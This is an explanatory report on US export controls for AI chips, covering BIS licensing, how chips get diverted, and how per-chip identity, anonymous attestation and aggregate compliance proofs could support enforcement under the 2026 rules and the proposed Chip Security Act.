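# Per-Chip Identity and Aggregate Compliance Proofs in AI Export Enforcement

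## How AI chip exports are licensed, checked and evaded

AI chip export controls are laws under which a government decides who abroad may obtain the processors that train and run advanced AI systems. The United States has had them since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants and enforces the licences, and it needs evidence that chips stay with the buyers and in the places it approved. If a data-centre company in Malaysia tells a BIS inspector that 10,000 licensed chips are in the building where they should be, the inspector could demand a list of the chips' individual numbers and match it against sales records. Or the inspector could ask only for proof that the statement is true, without learning which chips they are. Which check enforcement requires depends partly on what BIS already knows about the chips from the licence and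 the chain of sales behind it.

### What a licence covers

BIS keeps its controls in the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The October 2022 rules added advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules. Data-centre AI chips are classified mainly under code 3A090, and servers that contain them under 4A090.

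Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer as well as the code. A sale to China needs one. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that a sale to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China also needs one, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. The same rules apply to Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, the Regulations' list of places under a US arms embargo.

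Since 19 November 2026, BIS has also required licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from another law firm. (Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its authorisation does not allow.) Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. The Malaysian company in the example would therefore now need a licence for chips it could have bought without one in October, unless it has a US parent.

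An export licence permits a transaction with a specified item, quantity, destination, end user (the organisation that ultimately holds and operates the chips) and end use. An auditor can compare the licence with the invoice and shipping papers to check whether the parties and quantities match.

Some licences also carry conditions that last long after delivery. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to American users. The exporter must identify downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt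 that anyone can audit much of this once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

BIS investigates violations as well as granting licences. Kurland (2024), a senior enforcement official at the agency, told the Senate that its agents may inspect controlled goods anywhere in the United States, detain shipments, issue subpoenas, make arrests and check on buyers overseas. BIS can also fine companies on its own authority. Peters (2026), the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, puts the maximum fine at twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, and considers it too low to deter violations. The Justice Department brings criminal charges and seeks the extradition of suspects abroad. The biggest recent civil penalties that Peters lists, $252 million from Applied Materials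 and $95 million from Cadence, concerned chipmaking equipment and other technology, while the AI chip cases in the same testimony are criminal smuggling cases.

### From the designer to the data centre

An AI chip can pass through several owners before anyone uses it. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and contract factories make them, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the chips are then sold. Some customers buy directly from the designer, and others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Many buy through distributors, which usually sell to resellers rather than to the final customer. A handful of large firms, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, handle most of the distribution, while the resellers are numerous, mostly small and scattered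 around the world.

US officials can monitor exports most easily when the goods leave from the United States. Before they leave, the exporter must file the shipment's details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read the filing. A server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia produces no such filing, although the Regulations still apply to it.

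Records become sparse soon after a chip's first sale abroad. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they have "knowledge" of a planned diversion, a standard that also obliges them to ask questions. The foreign reseller is liable, because in the US government's phrase "the law follows the goods". But to prove a violation, BIS would need the reseller's books and perhaps a visit to its warehouse, and in practice both depend on a foreign government's help. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following the full paper trail of every chip is not feasible. They would check export documents only to confirm that American companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers.

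Licence applications and export filings give BIS quantities and end users, which add up to a running total of the chips a company has received. They do not show how many the company still has, and the general record-keeping rules do not require it to keep an inventory log. (BIS does require such logs from one small class of pre-approved data centres.) If the Malaysian company took delivery of 10,000 chips and quietly sold 2,000 of them last month, BIS's records would still show 10,000.

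People have evaded the controls all along this chain. At the start, Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Buyers can use forged documents and obscure ownership to get an order past the exporter's compliance staff. Chips can disappear in transit or from a warehouse, or leave the approved data centre after delivery. Inspections may not reveal that chips are missing. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that smugglers set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already on their way to China.

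A Chinese company can avoid importing chips by renting time on them in a third country. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence when a seller knows that chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipment.

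### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald divide checks on exported chips into those on location (are the chips still in the authorised place?), end user (is the organisation that bought them what it claims to be?) and end use (is the computing going to a forbidden purpose?). Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. As the CSIS analysis points out, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

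Location is the most tangible of the three. An inspector can walk into the building, count the servers and compare a sample of serial numbers, which makers assign and usually print on a label, with those in the company's reports to BIS. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but too labour-intensive to be routine. Checks on users happen mostly before the sale, when the exporter searches corporate filings for hidden owners. These checks can stop a sale to a front company, but they do not provide continuing surveillance after delivery.

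Checking how chips are used is harder still. The simplest method compares a buyer's declared purpose with its known line of business, and Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. The November 2026 rule makes this problem more pressing because it also covers changes of use. A data centre that starts out serving permitted customers and later rents computing on a large scale to Chinese-owned ones can fall under the licence requirement even if its chips never move.

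BIS has few people to do this work. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the agency, Kessler (2026) put the enforcement unit's fiscal year 2026 budget at $122 million, with 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas in fiscal 2027, and said the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". The request for the whole agency was $450 million and included 290 more enforcement agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* matched that total, which is $215 million above the 2026 level.

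The workload explains the request. BIS (2025) told Congress that each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases, with another 19 leads waiting. A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) reports over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, worth more than $500 billion, and just over 1,400 checks on end users abroad in that fiscal year, or roughly one check for every 32 applications. These figures cover every kind of controlled good, so the rate for AI chips could be higher or lower, but inspectors seem very unlikely to visit each data centre that holds licensed chips, let alone twice.

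Analysts draw different lessons from the shortage. The 2025 CSIS paper recommends spending the money on BIS itself, for investigators, overseas attachés and data analysis. It argues that technical signals from chips cannot replace an agency that can act on them. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even $450 million would leave BIS short. They favour checks that exporters or accredited private auditors can carry out with existing technology. The positions overlap, since Avellar and Grunewald also say that any suspicious result needs a human investigation. They add a way to decide where investigators should go first, which relies partly on a capability that advanced AI chips already have.

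### Device keys, signatures and attestations

That capability relies on a device key, a secret number that the maker gives each advanced chip. No other chip has the same key, and it is supposed never to leave the hardware. Each key is mathematically linked to a public number that anyone may know, but working out the secret number from the public one is impractical.

A chip can sign messages with its device key. It calculates the signature, a string of digits sent with the message, from the message and the chip's secret number. Anyone with the public number can then run a matching calculation, which succeeds only if the signature came from the right secret number and the message has not changed since, even by one character. A forger therefore can't reuse a signature from an old message on a new one, as they might with a signature in ink.

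An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about itself that someone elsewhere can check. Typically, the inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number. The chip puts this number in a short report with facts about itself, such as its model and the version of its internal software, and signs the report. The inspector's computer checks the signature and uses a certificate from the chip's maker to confirm that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. If the report contains the random number, the chip produced the report after the request arrived, so it cannot be a recording made earlier, for example before the chip was moved to another country.

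A chip's response time can also put an upper limit on its distance from a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's signed reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur ten milliseconds after the question went out, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since congestion or a deliberate detour can delay a signal over any distance. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rough version of this method has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own.

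Avellar and Grunewald also see a role for attestation in ordinary inspections. An inspector could use printed serial numbers as a quick screen, then request attestations from some of the machines while they are powered on. A replica server with a convincing sticker would fail the second check because it has no device key with which to sign. Chips in shipping crates cannot be checked this way because they have no power. The signature also does not name the chip's owner or the customer renting it, so the inspector has to look for those names in the sales records.

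## What a chip identity and a compliance proof each tell an inspector

An inspector who receives signed answers from a data centre's chips can ask whether each answer came from a real chip rather than a replica or a computer imitating one (genuineness), whether they counted each chip only once (distinctness), and which chip gave each answer (identity). The inspector can know that the answers are genuine without knowing that the chips are distinct, and can know that the chips are distinct without knowing which ones they are.

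Suppose the Malaysian company holds a licence for 10,000 chips and has secretly sold 500 of them to a buyer in China. It has 9,500 left, and the sold chips do not respond to the inspector's requests. The inspector's findings depend on the kind of evidence the company has to supply. The table starts with evidence that identifies an individual chip and ends with evidence that identifies none.

| Evidence | Claim | What the inspector learns | What the inspector must trust |
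|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | This machine is number X | Which chip the label describes | The label, and the records that list X |
| Signature by a known device key | The chip with key X answered this request | Which chip answered, with its model and software | The maker's certificate, and that nobody has copied the key |
| Registry entry | Company Y holds chip X at site Z | The chip's last recorded owner and place | Everyone who reports sales and moves to the registry |
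| Linkable pseudonym | A chip from the approved group answered under this code | How many different chips answered | That each chip has only one credential |
| Property proof | A chip with the required property answered | That the answer came from such a chip | Whoever checked the property |
| Aggregate compliance proof | At least 10,000 distinct licensed chips are in permitted countries | Whether the fleet as a whole meets the rule | The checks on single chips, and the method of adding them up |

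### Serial numbers, device keys and registries

Per-chip identity is evidence that singles out one chip and that an inspector can match to records of who bought and holds it. Serial numbers, device-key signatures and registry entries all provide it. The printed serial number is the cheapest, and an inspector can read it while the machine is off. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a company could move the identifier from one chip to another. If the Malaysian company filled its empty slots with 500 dummies carrying copied labels, an inspector who read only the labels would count 10,000 chips and find every number on the list.

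A signature by a known device key is hard to fake. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key that the maker fuses into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result of an attestation includes the chip's model, software versions, a random number and a unique identifier for the chip. An inspector who uses this system to check that a chip is genuine therefore also learns which chip it is, whether or not the inspection needs that. The result has no field for the chip's licence or location. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through mobile-phone networks, treats identity and location as separate problems for the same reason.

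With a device key, the inspector has to trust that the key has never left its chip. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that the security features around these keys do not protect against advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might be able to read the key out. The company could then sell the chip and leave a decoy to sign in its place. To hide the whole sale this way, it would first have to extract 500 keys.

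Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by small manufacturing differences. Before a chip goes on sale, the maker would run a program on it in which many processing units race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the maker would record it as a fingerprint. A checker could later have the chip run the program again, under conditions that change each time so that nobody can replay an old result.

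Tee and Happel tested chip fingerprinting on 24 H200 chips. They matched a new fingerprint to the right chip 98.8% of the time, and every time when they ran the fingerprinting program twice and took the better match. However, picking one chip out of 24 is far easier than picking one out of 10,000, and they have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same after transport or at different temperatures. A fingerprint also has to be compared with an earlier one from the same chip, so it identifies the chip and offers no anonymity.

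Device keys may not need perfect protection. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard is hardware on which tampering leaves visible traces, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. That standard would suit device keys if inspectors open some of the machines, but it would help less if they only check over the internet.

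To learn who owns a chip, the inspector needs a registry that links each chip's identity to its owner and location. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS create one. They would like it to cover resales abroad as well as exports from the United States, but they doubt that every reseller and foreign government would cooperate. Where they didn't cooperate, the registry would still show an old owner.

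In the example, 9,500 chips sign with known device keys. The inspector crosses them off the list of 10,000 and can identify the missing 500. A registry adds their last recorded holder, here the Malaysian company, because it never reported the sale. The entry establishes which company has to account for the chips, but it does not identify the buyer in China.

### Proving membership without giving a name

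A company that objects to handing over a list of every chip it owns could offer property proofs instead. A property proof gives evidence that a chip has a required property, such as being a genuine model in a permitted country, without revealing which chip it is.

The cryptography for this is older than AI chips. In the early 2000s, the computer industry was designing the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip for PCs. Banks, employers or websites might want to check that a machine had a genuine TPM, but its user might not want every check to identify the machine.

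The simplest solution described in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) is to put the same secret key in every module, so that all their signatures look alike. But if someone extracts that key from a single module and publishes it, nobody can tell real modules from fakes.

Another solution uses a trusted intermediary with a list of each genuine module's key. A module identifies itself to the intermediary, which certifies a temporary key for it to use with the checker. Camenisch notes that the intermediary has to take part in every transaction, and that modules lose their anonymity if its records reach the checker.

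An intermediary would be the easiest arrangement to set up for AI chips, because it could use the attestations they already produce. An accredited auditor could collect these, including the chips' identifiers, and report to BIS only how many different chips had produced valid attestations. BIS would have to trust the auditor to count honestly, and the company would have to trust the auditor to keep the identifiers private.

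Direct anonymous attestation (DAA), which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen devised in 2004, keeps the intermediary out of the checks. It is a kind of group signature. *Scrappy* (2023) explains that each member of a group signature scheme has a different private key but a single public key verifies all their signatures, so a checker can tell that a member signed but not which one. A manager admits and expels members. Many group signature schemes also have a set procedure for revealing who signed, called opening. DAA has none, and even the organisation that runs the group cannot find out who signed.

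A chip first has to enrol with that organisation, the issuer. The chip generates a new secret number and sends the issuer a disguised version of it. It also uses its device key to show that it is a genuine chip. If the issuer is satisfied, it signs the disguised number with its private key, and the chip converts the result into a valid signature on the secret, which becomes the chip's credential. The issuer knows which chip it has enrolled but has never seen the secret.

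At an inspection, the chip signs the inspector's random number and proves that it knows a secret the issuer has signed, without revealing either the secret or the original credential. The inspector needs only the issuer's public key, which is the same for every chip in the group. *Direct Anonymous Attestation for the Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Newton and colleagues, 2022) explains that the chip randomises its credential before each use. The issuer therefore cannot recognise the credential later, even by pooling records with the inspector.

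What a chip proves depends on which chips the issuer enrols. If the issuer enrols every genuine H200, a valid answer shows that some H200 sent it, and the Malaysian company could borrow 500 from a neighbour to pass the inspection. If the issuer enrols only the 10,000 chips on the company's licence, the borrowed chips fail. A smaller group also makes each chip easier to identify, which is why Birkholz and colleagues require a group large enough to prevent identification. Ten thousand chips would probably be enough, but a group of eight would do very little to hide which chip answered.

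No credential can show which country a chip is in, because it works just as well after the chip has moved. A property proof that includes location needs a separate measurement, such as the response-time check.

DAA still depends on per-chip identity because the issuer uses the device key at enrolment, but the inspector doesn't need the key after that. This is useful if the two are different organisations and only the issuer already has the sales records. If BIS were both issuer and inspector, it would know which 10,000 chips were in the group but still could not tell which one sent a particular answer.

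Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann (2016), in *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited*, report that millions of chips have DAA, and Intel disclosed in 2016 that it had shipped more than 2.4 billion keys for its own variant, Enhanced Privacy ID. Camenisch and colleagues also found flaws in the security proofs of several earlier schemes, so a government would want specialists to vet the exact version before relying on it. AI chips would also need new software, since their current attestations include an identifier.

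### Counting each chip once

Suppose the inspector asks the Malaysian company for 10,000 anonymous answers that nobody can link to one another. The company has only 9,500 chips, so it lets 500 of them answer twice. All 10,000 answers are valid because a genuine licensed chip produced each one, and the company passes. Given enough time, a single chip could have produced them all.

A linkable pseudonym prevents this. It is a code that shows two answers came from the same chip within one inspection, but does not reveal which chip. In DAA, the inspector begins by choosing a base name, which can be any text, such as "Malaysia, December 2026". A standard calculation turns the base name into a number *b*, the same for every chip. Each chip raises *b* to the power of its secret number *f*, divides by a large prime *p* and sends the remainder:

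*N* = *b*^*f* mod *p*

As a small example, suppose the prime is 23 and this year's base name gives *b* = 2. A chip with the secret 3 sends 2³ = 8. A chip with the secret 5 computes 2⁵ = 32 and sends 9, the remainder after dividing by 23. If either chip answers again this year, it has to send the same number, and the inspector discards the repeat. Next year's base name gives *b* = 3, and the same chips send 4 and 13. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secrets by trial and error and match the 4 to the 8. The prime in Camenisch's version has about 490 digits, which makes that impractical.

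The chip must also prove that it calculated *N* from its secret, or it could send a made-up code each time. Camenisch builds the proof from a method known as Schnorr's protocol:

1. The chip picks a random number *r* and sends *b*^*r*.
2. The inspector sends back a random number *c*.
3. The chip replies with *s* = *r* − *cf*.
4. The inspector checks that *b*^*s* × *N*^*c* equals *b*^*r*.

The two sides match because *N*^*c* equals *b*^(*cf*), and the exponents *r* − *cf* and *cf* add up to *r*. The random *r* hides *f* from the inspector, and a machine that does not know *f* can pass only by guessing. A longer proof of the same kind covers the issuer's signature, which ties the pseudonym to an enrolled chip. In practice the chip derives *c* from the other numbers with a fixed formula, so it can send everything in one message.

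With pseudonyms, the Malaysian company can supply only 9,500 different codes, so the inspector sees a shortfall of 500, but the codes don't identify which chips are present or missing. Programmers have used base names in the same way to limit how often an anonymous person can do something, as in *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (2018) and *Trollthrottle* (2020), a scheme against fake grassroots campaigns online.

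The count depends on the inspector's choice of base name. DAA also allows random bases, which make every answer unlinkable, and *Direct Anonymous Attestation* presents the choice as the user's. In an inspection, the inspector has to choose, because a company would pick the random option. The inspector must also use the same base name at all of a company's sites. Otherwise a chip that answered for one site could answer again for another under a new pseudonym.

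Using one base name for longer catches more double counting but reduces privacy. If BIS kept the same base name for ten years, each chip's code would stay the same throughout, and BIS could follow it from one inspection to the next. Once anyone linked the code to a serial number, the chip's whole inspection history would be tied to that number. Using a new base name for each inspection avoids this.

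Whether each credential represents a distinct chip also depends on the issuer. A chip that enrolled twice with different secrets would count as two chips. The issuer can prevent this because it sees the device key at enrolment. In Camenisch's scheme, the chip also sends the issuer a pseudonym at enrolment, so the issuer can tell a chip renewing its old credential from one trying to obtain a second. A dishonest issuer could give credentials to machines that are not AI chips, and the inspector's count would include them.

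Pseudonyms limit what a company gains from a stolen secret. If the company extracted the secret from one chip and loaded it into 500 decoys, all 500 would send the same pseudonym, and inspectors would count them as one chip. If the secret became public, inspectors could work out its pseudonym for any base name and reject it.

If the buyer in China cooperates, the 500 sold chips could answer over the internet, and the inspector would receive 10,000 different pseudonyms from 10,000 genuine licensed chips. The count would be correct, and only a location check could show that some of the chips were in the wrong country.

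An aggregate compliance proof leaves out even the pseudonyms. It supports a claim about a whole fleet, such as "at least 10,000 distinct licensed chips are in permitted countries", without listing the chips. A trusted auditor could count the chips' answers and sign the total. In principle, software could instead combine the answers into one mathematical proof that all are valid and that no pseudonym occurs twice. The Malaysian company could not produce such a proof for 10,000 chips, so the inspector would know that it was short, but not by how many chips. If the proof covered several companies together, the inspector would not know which was short.

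### Where the expected total comes from

A count of 9,500 chips shows a shortfall only because the inspector already knows that there should be 10,000. If the company could declare its own total, it would declare 9,500 and pass. Asking for identities would not help, because a missing chip sends no signature. Signatures from 9,500 known chips prove that those chips are present, but the inspector will not notice a missing one unless another record shows that it should be there.

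*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking that a country's declared computing complies with the rules from checking that it has no undeclared computing, which includes looking for hidden data centres. Better attestation helps mainly with checking declared computing.

The total has to come from someone other than the operator. For exports, the obvious sources are the licence and the exporter's shipping records. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would start earlier, with oversight of the factories and a registry of chip plants, chips and data centres. Their total would begin with the number of chips made, which a buyer cannot easily falsify.

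The kind of evidence determines how detailed these records must be. The inspector needs a list of all 10,000 identities to work out which 500 chips are missing, but only the expected total to find that 500 are missing. Avellar and Grunewald add that even a rough figure can help. If an inspector believes that a site should hold a very large number of chips but finds a building that could not house them, a violation is likely.

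The correct total also changes as chips break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Malaysian company would replace about 45 of its 10,000 chips annually. A count 45 short might therefore mean only that the company was waiting for spares, but 500 missing chips would be hard to explain that way.

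The company could also use replacements to cheat by reporting that 45 working chips had failed, receiving 45 new ones and selling the old ones. Its data centre would then hold 10,000 licensed chips, so a count would not reveal the sale. To prevent this, someone has to retire each old chip by its individual identity and preferably collect it.

With device keys, retiring a chip is simple because the maker can revoke its certificate. It is harder with anonymous credentials, for which Birkholz and colleagues describe two established methods. In one, the checker learns the chip's secret and rejects anything signed with it, but this works only if someone has extracted the secret. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* describes the other, Intel's method, in which a revocation list can contain past signatures and every chip has to prove that it did not make any of them.

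An issuer could also let all credentials expire each year and refuse to renew those of retired chips, which it would recognise by their device keys. But a supposedly broken chip could still answer as a member of the group until the next renewal.

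## What US rules and the Chip Security Act ask exporters to show

Some US export rules already require evidence about totals, such as how many chips a company sells to China compared with its American sales, and others require evidence about a particular shipment, buyer or data centre. The general rules do not require exporters to send BIS a list of the individual chips they have sold. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass as part of its annual defence bill, would allow BIS to collect such a list. But BIS could also meet the bill's mandatory requirements with evidence about whole fleets of chips.

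### What exporters must file, keep and ask

The electronic filing for goods leaving the United States lists the type of goods, quantity, value, recipient and licence. The Census Bureau (2025), which sets the reporting rules, divides the filing's contents into mandatory, conditional and optional items. A filing for 10,000 H200s bound for Malaysia therefore includes a quantity that BIS can compare with the licence, but it need not identify the individual chips.

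Exporters must also keep contracts, invoices and correspondence for five years and produce them if BIS asks. If an invoice lists serial numbers, BIS could use it to connect a seized chip with its first buyer. The Regulations require firearms exporters to keep a record of serial numbers, but they have no equivalent rule for chips.

Other duties concern the customer. Under BIS's "know your customer" guidance, exporters should watch for red flags, which are signs that a buyer may not be what it claims to be, such as a business with no obvious use for the product or an order whose final destination is a freight-forwarding company. According to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, BIS added eight red flags in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).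 An exporter who notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. These checks produce evidence about buyers, and an exporter could do them all properly without knowing where any of its chips were a year later.

Similar checks begin at the factory. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. How they can show this depends partly on who designed the chip. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule closed some of the options for designers in certain countries or with parent companies there. These checks are meant to catch front companies like those Huawei allegedly used at TSMC.

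Only data centres with validated end-user status have to account regularly for the chips they hold. BIS vets these data centres in advance, and exporters can then ship to them without a separate licence for each order. The operator must keep an inventory log and report to BIS every six months. If the Malaysian company had this status and reported 9,500 chips, BIS could compare that figure with the number delivered to the company and find that 500 were missing. But the operator writes the log, and if it still listed the 500 chips it had sold, BIS would have to check the log against the machines in the building, for which it would want serial numbers.

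### Totals in the 2026 rules

BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires several kinds of evidence in a single licence application. Besides meeting the cap at half of American shipments and the controls on remote use, exporters must certify that the Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American customers. Each shipment must also pass independent testing in the United States before it leaves.

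The limit of one half applies to total sales. If a company sells 400,000 chips to American users, it may sell up to 200,000 to China, and BIS can check this from sales figures without identifying individual chips. However, if a buyer in Texas claims to want 1,000 chips for its own use and smuggles them to China, those chips count as American sales unless the exporter finds out, and they raise the permitted exports to China by 500.

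The November 2026 rule also combines permission for individual sales with a limit on totals. BIS announced it on 15 November, four days before it took effect. The licence requirement now covers five countries, including Malaysia, and the rule's text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lets the Commerce Secretary add more. BIS also warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

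BIS has no chance to refuse sales to exempt buyers, those with a US headquarters or parent, but it receives a report from the seller.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's licence requirement for remote computing applies once a data centre provides customers from China and the other D:5 countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the Regulations' measure of computing speed. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, or under 8% of a fleet of 10,000.

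An operator would use customer contracts and usage records to show that it was below the threshold. The identities of the chips matter little, since a cloud company may move a customer's work between chips every few hours. Which data centres are included in the total is much more important, because BIS adds together those that share work as a single system. A company could not stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's computing between two linked sites.

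Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main subjects.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

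Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. In June 2026 he proposed adding a revised version to the defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The revised version would give the Commerce Secretary, who oversees BIS, one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-centre AI chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other that the Secretary names.

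The definition of a mechanism is broad. It includes:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations from a company that all the products are "accounted for";
- location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that a product has not gone to a destination of concern.

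An attestation in this list is a company's written assurance about its whole fleet, not a message signed by a chip. For example, an American cloud company with 10,000 licensed chips in Malaysia could periodically assure BIS that it had accounted for all of them, without identifying each one. The company would presumably check the chips against its own records, and BIS would rely on the company to be honest, as it would rely on an auditor.

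As a condition of these assurances, the bill requires the Secretary to determine that the American company or its subsidiaries have continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would make it harder to sell working chips that the company had reported as broken.

It is less clear whether a foreign company could use this option. The assurance may come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, but the control condition mentions only the US company and its subsidiaries. On a strict reading, the Malaysian company could not use the option for chips it owned and ran itself, even if the Secretary considered it reliable. On a looser reading, the condition applies only when the assurance comes from a US company. BIS would have to settle the point in its regulations.

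Huizenga's bill also allows the Secretary to keep a registry of covered products with "the location and current end-user of each such product". To compile it, the Secretary could demand information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips.

The text most naturally means that each chip would have its own entry, which would be per-chip identity. It does not mention serial numbers or device keys, though, and a coarser record might be enough for BIS. A single entry could state that 10,000 H200s belong to the Malaysian company and are in a particular building. As long as that remained true, the entry would give the location and end user of every chip. But if police in Shenzhen seized an H200, BIS could not tell from the record whether it came from that building or from another company.

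BIS would also have to decide whether to register chips or servers, since a covered product can be a chip or a whole computer. If it registered servers with eight chips each, the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips would become 1,250 entries. The company could then remove and sell chips from some servers without changing the number of entries.

### Failed checks, foreign data laws and kill switches

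BIS's final regulations "may include" a requirement that a company report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a product has stayed out of a destination of concern. The company would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Signs of tampering would also count as a failure.

The contents of such a report would depend on the mechanism. If a location check failed, the company could probably identify the chip that had not responded. If the company had been giving assurances about its whole fleet, it might report only that it could account for 9,500 of its 10,000 chips. The bill leaves the reporting procedure to BIS, which must ask for public comments on how companies should share the information securely.

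The reporting duty would cover only some kinds of diversion. If the Malaysian company sold 500 chips to an unapproved buyer in Thailand, it would probably be violating its licence, but the chips would not have reached a destination of concern unless the Secretary had added Thailand to the list. The main requirement also does not cover remote use. The Secretary must study mechanisms that could reveal whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, but the bill's compulsory mechanisms have to verify only whether a product has been diverted.

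Some countries have data-localisation laws, which require certain information to stay inside their borders. A foreign operator might argue that such a law prevents it from sending BIS a list of its chips and their locations. The June text directs the Secretary to explain how the regulations would work in those countries and to provide flexibility where the laws call for "novel or flexible approaches". An aggregate compliance proof would be one such approach, because the detailed records could remain in the country while BIS received the total. It is unclear how often this would matter, since many data-localisation laws mainly cover personal information and may not apply to a chip's serial number.

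The bill also lists measures that it does not direct the Secretary to require. One is a mechanism that hinders how a chip works, such as a remote kill switch or a geofence that stops the chip from running outside permitted locations. Another is a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. These clauses do not ban either measure, and another clause preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws.

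The limit on hardware changes probably would not prevent the use of anonymous credentials, because it covers only physical changes for location checks and the credentials require new software.

### How the text changed

The bill has included the record of each product since 2025, but its drafters have changed much of the text around it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) shows edits to the original bill.

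| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Make it possible to verify whether a product has gone to a destination of concern |
| Company assurances that all products are accounted for | Not listed | From US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries | Also from others the Secretary considers reliable |
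| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Compulsory | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Record of each product's location and end user | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Who must supply information for the record | Licence holders | Licence holders | Anyone in the supply chain |

The earlier reporting duty was both compulsory and wider. A licence holder with credible information that a chip was at the wrong location or with the wrong user would have had to report it promptly, even if the chip had not left Malaysia. The original bill also required the Secretary to study how to verify what work a chip was doing and how to change the functions of illegally acquired chips, but the June 2026 text mentions neither topic.

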